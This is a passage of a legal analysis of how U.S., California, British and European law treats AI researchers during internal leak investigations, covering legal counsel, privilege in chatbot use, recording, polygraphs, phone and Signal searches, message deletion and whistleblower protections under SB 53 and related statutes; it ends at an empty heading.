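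Under professional conduct rules in California and elsewhere, a company lawyer who knows that a researcher has a lawyer for the matter generally can't question the researcher about it unless the researcher's lawyer consents. A researcher who says "I have a lawyer for this" can therefore stop an interview with company counsel, at least until the two lawyers have spoken. The rule does not bind a security officer acting independently, and it does not stop the company from treating the delay as a refusal.

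Companies sometimes offer to pay for an employee's lawyer. The lawyer must then get the employee's informed consent to the arrangement, keep the employee's information confidential and take no instructions from the company about the case. But a lawyer who relies on the company for future work might be reluctant to recommend suing it.

A company may also offer one lawyer to several employees. This is cheaper and works well if their accounts agree, but it becomes a problem if one employee could benefit by blaming another. In the case of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the company's reported reasons differed so much that a defense suited to one might not have suited the others.

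OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware law distinguishes *indemnification*, covering someone's legal costs and sometimes their liability, from *advancement*, paying the costs as they arise, before the case is decided. A company may indemnify an employee who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were not acting against its interests. It must reimburse directors and certain senior officers who successfully defend a case connected with their role. An ordinary researcher has no such guarantee unless the company's bylaws or a contract provides one.

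Without advancement, a researcher may have to pay large legal bills before getting any reimbursement. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer whom Goldman Sachs accused of taking its source code, sought advancement under bylaws that covered "officers". He was a vice president, a title Goldman gave to thousands of people. After years of litigation over whether that made him an officer, a Delaware judge ruled against him in 2016. A "member of technical staff" at an AI company would probably have an even weaker claim under similar wording.

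California gives ordinary employees more help by requiring employers to cover necessary losses and expenses, including reasonable legal fees, that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. If an outside company sued a researcher over an authorized cybersecurity test, the employer would probably have to pay for the defense. But the law generally doesn't require an employer to pay for an employee's lawyer in a dispute with that employer, so it is unlikely to cover advice before an internal interview.

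A company under pressure may break even an established promise to pay for an employee's lawyer. The accounting firm KPMG had long paid its employees' legal bills, but stopped when federal prosecutors made clear that stopping might help it avoid indictment. In 2008 the Second Circuit held the government responsible for KPMG's decision and upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 of the firm's former partners and employees. Under current Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not consider whether a company is paying its employees' lawyers.

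### Preparing with a chatbot

A researcher who can't find a lawyer by the next morning may turn to a chatbot, which is riskier than it looks. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to work out possible defenses after he learned he was the target of a criminal investigation. He later shared the results with his lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these conversations.

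Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read Heppner's conversations with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, so the conversations were not between a lawyer and a client. They were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to keep users' prompts and Claude's answers and to disclose both to others, including regulators. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterward did not make them privileged. The judge added that Heppner had waived the privilege over anything his lawyers had told him that he then typed into Claude.

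Heppner also failed to show that the documents were work product, because his lawyers had not asked him to create them. The judge suggested that the result on privilege might have been different if they had. A researcher who has a lawyer therefore has good reason to ask the lawyer before using a chatbot.

Two other federal courts have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan employment case, the defendant demanded everything about how Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself, had used AI in the lawsuit, according to Mealey's *Attorneys Weigh In On Work Product, Attorney-Client Privilege In The AI Age*. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports that a magistrate judge refused the demand, reasoning that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so typing something into one does not disclose it to an opponent. A Colorado court took a similar view in *Morgan v. V2X*, according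 to Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus*.

A researcher who sues their employer may be closer to Warner's position than to Heppner's. Federal rules for civil cases protect material that people prepare for their own lawsuits, as well as material their lawyers prepare. But McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that *Warner* was a ruling on work product and did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied. Notes made before an interview might not be protected as work product if the researcher was not yet expecting a lawsuit.

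The larger problem at an AI company is that the employer may run the chatbot. An OpenAI researcher who asks ChatGPT how to answer OpenAI's investigators is storing a defense plan on OpenAI's systems. The risk is clearest with a work account, but even with a personal account the researcher has to trust the company not to look. Paying for a business version may not help either. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's reasoning extends to some of them.

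Using a competitor's chatbot keeps the conversation away from the employer, but a researcher who describes an unreleased model to it gives confidential information to a rival. Courts can also order the release of chat logs. Owen reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (December 2026) that a federal judge in California had ordered the publication of logs that OpenAI had fought to keep secret. Those logs concerned a mass shooting, so a judge might treat a researcher's private preparations quite differently.

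### Recording the interview

In California, recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it is a crime. A conversation is confidential if someone in it reasonably expects that nobody is recording or listening in, which will usually be true of an investigation interview. A first offense can bring a fine of up to $2,500 and up to a year in jail. The person recorded can also sue for $5,000 per violation, or three times their actual losses if that is more.

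A researcher probably couldn't use a secret recording as evidence in a civil lawsuit over the dismissal, because California law generally excludes it. The company's investigators can't secretly record the researcher either. California's recording law can also apply to video calls and to calls with people in other states. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied it to calls between people in California and a brokerage office in Georgia, even though Georgia required only one person's consent.

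Federal labor law may protect a researcher from being fired for recording an interview, but that protection is shaky. In a case involving Starbucks, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) protected employees who had secretly recorded managers. Parsons Behle's *A New NLRB Majority and a Long List of Precedents* says the ruling can apply even if the recording breaks state wiretapping law, but lists it among the precedents the board's new majority may reverse. The protection is for employees acting together over working conditions, so it might not help a researcher who records an interview only to defend themselves.

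OpenAI might be especially unsympathetic to secret recording after finding a concealed device in one of its conference rooms. A researcher can ask for permission to record and take notes if the company refuses. They can also write a detailed account of the questions and answers immediately afterward and send it to their own lawyer. That account would be useful evidence if the company's summary leaves out an answer.

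British law is more permissive. An employee generally doesn't commit a crime by recording their own meeting, and employment tribunals sometimes accept secret recordings as evidence. But the employer may still treat the recording as misconduct.

### Lie detectors

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie-detector test, and from punishing an employee who refuses one. The Act also covers voice-stress analyzers and similar devices, so it would probably apply to an AI tool that claimed to detect lies from someone's voice.

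An exception lets a company request a polygraph test when it is investigating economic loss from theft, industrial espionage or similar acts, which could include a leak of trade secrets. The employee must have had access to what was lost, and the company must have reasonable grounds beyond that access to suspect them. The company must give the employee a written explanation at least 48 hours before the test, and the employee can stop the test at any time. The company can't punish them over the result, or for refusing, without other evidence.

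California law is stricter and prohibits private employers from requiring a polygraph at all. They can ask an employee to take one, but must first explain in writing that the employee has the right to refuse. Exceptions in the federal Act let the government test some employees of defense and intelligence contractors. A researcher on a classified project could therefore face a government polygraph that the company could not require.

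### Does the company have to be fair?

The California Supreme Court set a standard for fair investigations in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), but it mainly protects employees whose contracts limit the company's right to dismiss them. An insurance brokerage fired Ralph Cotran, an executive, after two women accused him of sexual harassment. He sued, arguing that the company had implicitly promised not to fire him without good cause. A jury decided he had not done what the women alleged and awarded him about $1.8 million.

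The state's high court held that the jury should have decided whether the company honestly and reasonably believed that Cotran had committed misconduct. An employer can meet this standard even if it is wrong about what happened, but it must act in good faith and reach a reasoned conclusion based on substantial evidence. It must gather that evidence through an appropriate investigation, tell the employee what they are accused of and give them a chance to respond.

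If *Cotran* applied to the three OpenAI researchers, they could argue that they had no chance to respond to the rumored "board-level memo". But an employee who has signed an at-will agreement usually can't claim that the company implicitly promised to fire them only for good cause.

A poor investigation can still help an at-will employee who sues for retaliation. If the company interviewed only the accusers, ignored obvious records or never asked for the researcher's account, a jury might conclude that it had already decided to fire the researcher and was looking for an excuse. In *Nazir v. United Airlines* (2009), a California appeals court treated flaws in an investigation as evidence that the employer's stated reason was an excuse. The researcher would still need to link the dismissal to something the law protects, such as a safety report.

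British tribunals apply a test much like the one in *Cotran* whenever an employee with enough service claims that a dismissal for misconduct was unfair. The employer must have genuinely believed the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds, after a reasonable investigation. An AI company that dismissed one researcher in London and another in San Francisco after the same careless investigation could lose the London case because of the carelessness alone.

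## Which devices, accounts and messages may the company search?

An American company can search almost anything on its own equipment if it has told employees that it might. It has weaker rights to search employees' own accounts and phones. Section 980 of California's Labor Code also limits what an employer may ask to see.

### Company laptops and chat systems

The company's written policy usually determines how much privacy an employee can expect. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), an employer had given an executive one computer for the office and another for home, and he had signed a policy that allowed monitoring. After the company fired him for viewing pornography at work, he sued, and the company asked for the home computer. He objected that it held his tax returns and family letters. A California appeals court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy because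 he had agreed to the policy, though the trial judge could limit the inspection to relevant material. A court would probably treat a researcher's personal files on a company laptop the same way.

Employees find it hard to win a case under California's constitutional right to privacy. *Deflategate and the California workplace* (Pease and Starkman, 2017) sets out the test from *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009). The employee needs a recognized privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious intrusion, and the employer can still win if it shows that it had a good enough reason. In *Hernandez*, a home for abused children hid a camera in an office to catch whoever was using a computer there at night to view pornography. The two women who worked in the office sued. The California Supreme Court accepted that they could expect some privacy, but ruled for the employer because the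 surveillance was narrow and had never recorded them.

The best-known U.S. Supreme Court case on work messages, *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), involved a public employer. A California police department had given Sergeant Jeff Quon a pager, and he kept exceeding its monthly limit. The department read two months of his messages to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. In one month he had sent or received 456 messages during working hours, and at most 57 were about work. The Court assumed, without deciding, that he could expect some privacy. It upheld the search because the search had a legitimate work purpose and was not excessive. The department had left out the messages he sent off duty.

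*Quon* applies the Fourth Amendment, so it would directly protect a researcher at a government AI institute but not one at a private company like OpenAI. It also left open whether a supervisor's assurance can override a written policy. Quon's supervisor had told him that nobody would read his messages if he paid the extra charges, which contradicted the written policy. If a manager at an AI company similarly told staff that nobody reads their direct messages, a researcher could cite that assurance, but most written policies say that only a formal change can alter them.

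The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits unauthorized access to messages stored with a communications service. It exempts the service's provider, so a company can generally read email on a server it runs itself. If an outside firm hosts the messages, the company normally relies on its contract and on the consent employees give through its policies. In Quon's case, the Ninth Circuit held that the pager company had violated the Act by giving his messages to the city, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not review that ruling.

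### Logs of the company's own AI tools

The same rules apply to what employees type into AI tools that the company provides for work, but the logs of these tools can reveal much more than email. A researcher might ask an internal model whether a test result looks suspicious, then use it to find related documents and draft a complaint. The log would record the researcher's suspicion before they had decided whether to tell anyone. It could later help them prove that they were worried about the result before the company began investigating them, but the company decides how long to keep the log.

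No American statute appears to give these logs special protection. California's consumer privacy law requires large employers to tell staff what kinds of personal information they collect and why, but generally lets them collect it.

A personal account with the employer's own chatbot is a harder case, because the company wouldn't need to ask for the password. Section 980 restricts what an employer may ask of its employees and doesn't address data already on the company's servers. The Stored Communications Act may not help either, because it has an exemption for providers and it is unclear how far it covers chatbots. The researcher would have to rely mainly on the company's privacy policy and the state constitution.

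### Work accounts on personal phones

A company rarely needs an employee's phone to read work email or chat, because it can get both from the server. Many companies require staff to install software that separates work apps from the rest of the phone and can lock or erase those apps remotely. Agreeing to this software lets the company manage the work apps, but doesn't by itself let the company read the employee's other messages.

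A company can do more damage by erasing a personal device than by reading it. In *Rajaee v. Design Tech Homes* (2014), a Texas employer remotely wiped the personal iPhone of an employee who had resigned, deleting his own photos and messages along with the company's data. A federal judge dismissed his claims under the Stored Communications Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A researcher who connects a personal phone to company systems could therefore lose the evidence stored on it as soon as their job ends.

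### Personal accounts opened on work machines

A researcher who checks personal email on a work laptop leaves traces, such as downloaded files and saved copies of web pages. If the policy is clear, the company can generally examine these as part of the laptop, but signing in to the email account can be illegal. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a gym owner used a former employee's Hotmail password, saved on a company computer, to read his email. The gym's policy said employees had no privacy on its systems, but a federal court in New York held that the owner had violated the Stored Communications Act, because the messages were on Microsoft's servers and the employee had never authorized her to read them there.

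The Act gives much less protection to messages on a phone. In *Garcia v. City of Laredo* (2012), someone took a police dispatcher's phone from an unlocked locker and showed its contents to city officials, who fired her. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that the Act protects messages stored with a service provider but not texts and photos stored on the phone. Signal keeps message history on users' devices, not on its servers, so under *Garcia* the Act would give little protection to a researcher whose employer looked through their Signal chats on a phone.

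### What section 980 says

California passed section 980 in 2012 after reports that employers were asking job applicants for their Facebook passwords. The current text, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 980*, defines "social media" to include "instant and text messages" and email, so it covers Signal. The section does not define "personal", which could matter if a researcher used a private Signal account to talk to an outside evaluator about work.

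An employer may not "require or request" that an employee do any of three things:

- disclose a username or password so that the employer can get into personal social media;
- open personal social media in the employer's presence;
- divulge any personal social media, unless the exception for investigations applies.

The exception preserves an employer's existing right to "request an employee to divulge" personal social media. The employer must reasonably believe the material is relevant to an investigation of alleged misconduct or lawbreaking, and may use it only for that investigation or a related proceeding. A separate provision lets employers ask for the password to a device they issued.

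The wording suggests that the exception for investigations applies only to asking an employee to divulge. The ban on that refers to the exception, while the bans on asking for passwords and on watching an employee open an account do not. The bill's history also suggests this, since an amended version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that lawmakers replaced a general right to "investigate" with the narrower right to ask an employee to divulge. But the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2012) described the change as "technical and clarifying", so lawmakers may not have meant to narrow the right.

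Employers' advisers read the exception more broadly. *Restricted Access to Personal Social Media Account*, guidance from the California Chamber of Commerce, says employers can "require" employees to log in to personal social media or divulge it during an investigation. That reading seems too generous to employers, because the exception uses the word "request" and the statute elsewhere distinguishes requiring from requesting. No published appellate decision appears to have settled the question.

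### A request to unlock a phone and show Signal chats

Suppose a California AI company calls a researcher into a room and asks them to unlock their phone and open Signal, as OpenAI's security staff reportedly did in September 2026. Section 980 would apply in roughly this order.

1. **Who owns the phone?** If the company issued it, the company can demand the passcode. It is less clear that this also entitles the company to read a private Signal account on the phone, because the provision covers access to the device and does not mention the accounts on it.
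2. **What did the company ask for?** If the phone is the researcher's own, asking for its passcode in order to read Signal looks like asking for a password to personal social media. Asking the researcher to unlock it and scroll through chats while an officer watches looks like asking them to open personal social media in the employer's presence. On the narrower reading, both requests are unlawful even during an investigation. Asking the researcher to send copies of particular messages would be lawful if the exception's conditions are met.
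3. **Why these messages?** The company needs a reasonable belief that they are relevant. If a news article revealed details of a model, asking for a researcher's September messages with a named outsider about that model is fairly easy to defend. Asking to see every chat on the phone is not, since most would have nothing to do with the leak.
4. **What does the company do with them?** Suppose the investigation is about a leak to a journalist, and the chats instead reveal that the researcher told an evaluator too much. The researcher could argue that a dismissal for the second matter breaks the rule that the material be used only for the original investigation. The company would reply that the matters are related, or that its investigation covered all mishandling of information from the start. A written statement of the scope, dated before the search, would help to settle this.

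The statute bars an employer from punishing a researcher who refuses an unlawful request. Protection is much less certain if the request was lawful. The word "request" implies that an employee can decline, but the statute also says it does not prohibit a dismissal "otherwise permitted by law", and at-will employment permits most dismissals.

A researcher is usually safer asking the company to put its request in writing, specifying the allegation and the messages it wants, than refusing outright. The researcher can also offer to have their own lawyer search the phone and hand over anything relevant, which would answer the company's legitimate questions without exposing messages from family, doctors or other employees.

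Enforcement is weak. California's *AB 1844* (2012), which created section 980, exempts the state's Labor Commissioner from having to investigate violations. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips presumed in *California Joins Maryland and Illinois in Restricting Employers' Access* that employees could therefore sue directly. They would probably have to sue at their own expense and after losing their jobs.

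### Is consent free if the job depends on it?

An employee who hands over an unlocked phone may later argue they had no real choice. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2012), an analysis of the section 980 bill, describes a case where this argument worked. Two restaurant workers, Pietrylo and Marino, ran a private MySpace page where staff complained about their employer. A manager asked a third employee, St. Jean, for her password. She admitted nobody had threatened her, but said she felt she had to provide it. The employer fired Pietrylo and Marino, and in 2009 a New Jersey jury found that the manager had coerced St. Jean's consent.

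A California case about lie detectors, *McDoniel v. Kavry Management* (2025), supports the same argument. After thieves took about $70,000 in cash and marijuana from a licensed grower, its owner sent a polygraph examiner to the site. Steven McDoniel took the test, "failed" it and lost his job. The employer argued that it had never required the test. But a colleague had told employees that they needed to take it, the examiner had opened with "You know why you're here", and nobody had said it was optional. The jury found that McDoniel had taken the test only because he believed he had to, and awarded him $100,000. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding and the award.

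A meeting with corporate security could feel much the same, but the analogy has limits. Section 980, unlike California's polygraph law, doesn't require written notice of a right to refuse. The grower also fired McDoniel over the result of a test that lawmakers considered unreliable, whereas a leaked document found in a Signal chat is good evidence.

*McDoniel* may be more useful to someone who refused. The court held that the polygraph law could support a wrongful-dismissal claim, partly because that law protects all private-sector employees and not just one person. Section 980 protects employees just as widely. The court also noted that earlier decisions on privacy more generally conflict. One allowed a claim by an employee fired for refusing a drug test, while another rejected a similar claim because the right to privacy is "a private right, not a public one". In 2017, Pease and Starkman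 found no California case that decided whether an employer can fire someone for refusing to hand over data from a personal phone.

### Messages to one's own lawyer

In *Holmes v. Petrovich Dev. Co* (2011), the California Court of Appeal held that an executive assistant's emails to a lawyer about suing her employer were not privileged. Gina Holmes had sent them from her work account, and the handbook she had signed banned personal email and warned that the company might inspect any message. The court compared sending the emails to consulting a lawyer in the employer's conference room "in a loud voice, with the door open".

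New Jersey's highest court reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency*. Marina Stengart also used a company laptop, but she wrote to her lawyer through her personal, password-protected Yahoo account. The company's experts later recovered copies from the hard drive. The court held that she could reasonably expect the messages to stay private, as Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Supreme Court Rules That Employees Retain Privacy And Privilege* (2010) reports. It also held that the company's lawyers had broken a professional rule in handling the emails. According to Jones Day's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Detailed Notice in Employer Electronic Communications Policies* (2010), the protection applied regardless of the employer's policy.

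The two decisions conflict less than they appear to because Holmes used a work account and Stengart a personal one, as Fisher Phillips' *California Court Emails Sent to Plaintiff's Attorney on Employer's Computer* also points out. Either decision might apply to a California researcher who used personal email on a work laptop. The *Holmes* court relied heavily on the company's warnings about its computers, so a judge might extend that ruling to any message on the machine. A judge might equally follow *Stengart*, since the company could not normally read the account. A researcher can avoid the problem by contacting a lawyer only from their own device and account, and not over the office network.

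### Deletion and disappearing messages

In American civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence begins when someone reasonably expects a lawsuit. A preservation notice makes the duty explicit, but the duty can begin before the notice arrives. It also applies to employees who expect to sue, so a researcher who tells a friend "I'm going to sue them" and then lets their messages disappear may be destroying evidence in their own case.

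Federal judges can impose their harshest penalties for lost messages, such as telling the jury to assume the messages were damaging, only if the person responsible meant to keep them from the other side. But an employer can dismiss an at-will employee for breaking a record-keeping rule even if the deletion was careless. Deletion can also be a crime if the person intends to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not started yet. A private leak inquiry alone would not qualify, but deleting messages is riskier for a researcher who expects the company to call the FBI.

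Deleting messages is stronger evidence of hiding something when it starts after a person learns of an investigation. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), a businessman learned that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, was investigating him. The next day he and a colleague switched to Signal and turned on automatic deletion. They deleted the app shortly before experts were due to copy their phones. The judge allowed an inference that the lost messages would have hurt them. By contrast, if two people set a one-week timer a year before anyone suspected a leak, the setting is very weak evidence that they were hiding something.

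In *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over self-driving car secrets, the judge let Waymo tell the jury that Uber's staff had used disappearing messages and let Uber explain its legitimate reasons for using them. The companies settled during the trial in 2018, before the jury decided which explanation to believe. An employer's investigators could likewise ask when and why someone turned on disappearing messages before treating it as evidence of guilt.

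There are good security reasons to use disappearing messages. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American phone networks, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised likely targets, such as senior officials, to use encrypted apps like Signal, and noted that disappearing messages can improve privacy. AI researchers who know the details of unreleased models are also plausible targets for spies.

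Employers and regulators need records, but a disappearing-message timer deletes the copies on both people's devices. The obvious compromise is for companies to approve a secure channel for sensitive discussions and keep the records there under strict access controls. A researcher who learns of an investigation should turn off automatic deletion at once and ask a lawyer before deleting anything, however personal.

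### Janneke Parrish and Apple

Janneke Parrish's dismissal shows how deleting data can become a separate offense. Parrish was a program manager for Apple Maps in Texas and a leader of #AppleToo, a movement of employees who spoke out about pay and working conditions. In September 2021, details of a companywide meeting reached the press. Chief executive Tim Cook emailed staff that Apple was trying to find the leakers and that they "do not belong here", according to Insurance Journal (2025).

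On September 30, human resources and corporate security told Parrish she was under investigation for possibly leaking the meeting, and took her work devices. In TechYes' *Apple too organizer janneke parrish interview* (2021), she said she had first deleted apps containing personal information. One was the trading app Robinhood, and she joked that Apple didn't need to know how much she had lost on GameStop shares. The others were Pokémon GO and Google Drive, according to iMore's *Apple just fired the person behind the #AppleToo movement*, which adds that Apple reportedly treated the deletions as "non-compliance". Apple fired her in October.

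Her explanation is believable for Robinhood and Pokémon GO. Google Drive is a harder case, because people use it to store and share documents, which is what leak investigators look for. Removing the app from a device doesn't normally delete files stored online, but Apple could no longer see what the device had held. Once Apple could say that she had interfered with the inquiry, it didn't need to prove that she was the leaker. *Apple fires another employee who urged workers to speak out* (Gurman and Eidelson, 2021) noted that it was unclear what had prompted the review of Parrish. The New York Times had, however, quoted her discussing an internal meeting that September.

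Parrish filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board in November 2021. In January 2025, the board's prosecutors issued a complaint against Apple, which denied wrongdoing. MacTech's *NLRB postpones two complaint cases against Apple* (2025) reported that by April the board had postponed the case indefinitely, after the Trump administration picked one of Apple's lawyers to be the board's top prosecutor. On September 26, the prosecutors' office, then under acting head William Cowen, withdrew the allegations about Parrish's dismissal, Cook's email, Apple's confidentiality rules and its surveillance of workers.

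The withdrawal was a prosecutor's decision, so nobody ruled on whether the dismissal was lawful. A regional director wrote that the agency had "carefully investigated" the claims, but under Cowen it had also dropped or narrowed many other cases inherited from the previous administration. A researcher who relies on federal labor law after a search therefore faces a long wait, and a change of government may end the case.

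### European limits

Under European law, courts consider whether a search was proportionate as well as whether the employer gave a warning. The leading case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), involved an engineer whose employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to communicate with customers. The company monitored the account for about a week in 2007 and confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. It then fired him for personal use of company equipment. He knew that the company banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had told him in advance that it might read his messages.

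The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect an employee's privacy. It told national courts to consider whether the employer gave advance notice, how much it read and for how long, whether it had a good reason, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and what happened to the employee as a result. The court wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". In *Holmes*, by contrast, a clear enough policy removed even the privacy of messages to a lawyer.

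Employers can still investigate serious wrongdoing. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras without warning staff, because the supermarket reasonably suspected large-scale theft and filmed for only ten days.

Britain follows the European Convention on Human Rights and has its own data-protection law. Its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued guidance in 2023 telling employers who monitor workers to have a clear purpose, use the least intrusive method and tell staff. Employers must assess the risks in advance if monitoring is likely to seriously affect people's rights. The office considers covert monitoring justified only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. It warns that workers' consent is rarely valid, because they may feel unable to refuse.

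If an AI company in London asked a researcher to unlock a personal phone, it couldn't safely rely on the researcher's consent as its legal basis. It would need another basis, such as a legitimate interest in stopping a leak, and would have to explain why asking for specific messages was not enough. Even if the company broke these rules, a British employment tribunal could still consider the messages, and might find the researcher's dismissal fair if they proved serious misconduct.

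## Which laws and company policies protect a researcher who reports a danger?

The United States has no general law protecting people who warn about dangerous technology. A researcher's protection depends on who they are, what they report and whom they tell, and any one of these can disqualify them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in company equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Whistleblower law offered him little help because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and the risks he feared weren't illegal.

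### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, was partly meant to fill this gap. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. Companies rarely publish their training figures, so a researcher may not know whether the law covers their employer.

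SB 53 gives its main protection to a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a theft of model weights that causes harm. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies. LawAI thinks most employees who work on AI safety probably do too, but a court could limit the term to people who deal with the worst risks. A researcher who studies how chatbots affect teenagers might then not qualify.

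California's AI whistleblower protections do not cover contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and the California Assembly's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. This is a large gap because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and find weaknesses.

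The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

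- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help doesn't count, however large. LawAI also points out that a model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate events and still not meet the single-incident test.

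The researcher doesn't have to be right, but "reasonable cause" is hard to apply to a danger nobody has seen yet. Suppose a test suggests a 2% chance that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. The law gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so the researcher has to guess whether a judge would agree that 2% is enough. Someone who reported the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face breach before it happened would have had a similar problem, because it would have been hard to show that those weaknesses could cause a billion dollars of damage.

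Finally, SB 53 protects a report only if it goes to certain recipients. Under the text on FindLaw, a covered employee can tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. Constantin describes lawmakers who were asking OpenAI about its dismissals, and SB 53 might therefore not have protected a researcher who wrote to them.

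### The anonymous channel

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report.

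The duty to inform directors is probably the most useful part, because a manager can't hide a report that the board will see within three months. The protection of anonymity is weaker. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify a reporter, and that they could often succeed. If only four people ran a particular test, the company can tell that one of them wrote a report describing its results.

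Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but is protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their concern. A researcher with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

A researcher who sues for retaliation under SB 53 can ask the court for a temporary order while the case is pending, and can recover legal fees if they win. LawAI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of the law.

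### Section 1102.5, the general California law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers every employee in the state, not just those who work on safety. It protects those who report a suspected violation of the law to any government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It doesn't protect those who warn about something dangerous but legal.

California's whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a company can't argue that a safety researcher was merely doing their work. It also protects employees who tell their employer about a violation the employer already knows of. The California Supreme Court held this in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), which concerned a bartender who had complained to her boss about unpaid wages. A company therefore can't escape the law by showing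 that its executives had seen the test results before the researcher complained.

SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful to researchers by making some safety failures illegal. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they can't make materially false statements about those risks. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

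A researcher at a large developer is usually better protected when reporting that the company skipped a test its framework promises than when reporting that a model is too dangerous to release. Any employee can report the skipped test as a suspected violation, but protection for reporting the danger depends on the researcher being a covered employee and the danger reaching the catastrophic threshold.

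Section 1102.5 doesn't apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets or lawyer-client communications. In a leak investigation, a company could use this exception to argue that it punished the researcher for revealing a trade secret and not for reporting a violation. SB 53's retaliation rule has no such exception, so a covered employee would do well to rely on both laws. It is unclear how courts will reconcile the two.

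### Fraud and trade secrets

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud or violations of securities rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. These companies include Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the law to employees of a public company's private contractors, though it is unclear how far this would help someone at a privately held AI lab.

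The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also protects people who report securities violations, but only if they report to the SEC. Paul Somers, an executive at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected violations to senior management and lost his job. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he hadn't reported to the SEC before he was fired. The Act can apply to private companies because they also sell shares to investors. It offers rewards of 10% to 30% of the money collected in successful cases with penalties above $1 million.

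Neither law makes an unsafe model reportable in itself. A researcher would have to connect the danger to deception, for example by showing that executives told investors a model had passed tests that it had failed. With evidence, that would be a strong case, but many serious disagreements about safety don't involve deception.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from lawsuits and prosecution under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also use the secret in a retaliation lawsuit if they file any document containing it under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees.

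The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets depends on a suspected violation of law. If a covered employee tells California's attorney general about a catastrophic but lawful danger and includes details of how the model works, SB 53 would forbid the company from retaliating, but the federal immunity might not apply. The employee could describe the danger without the technical secrets until a lawyer has considered whether the immunity covers them.

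### Proposals in Congress and New York's law

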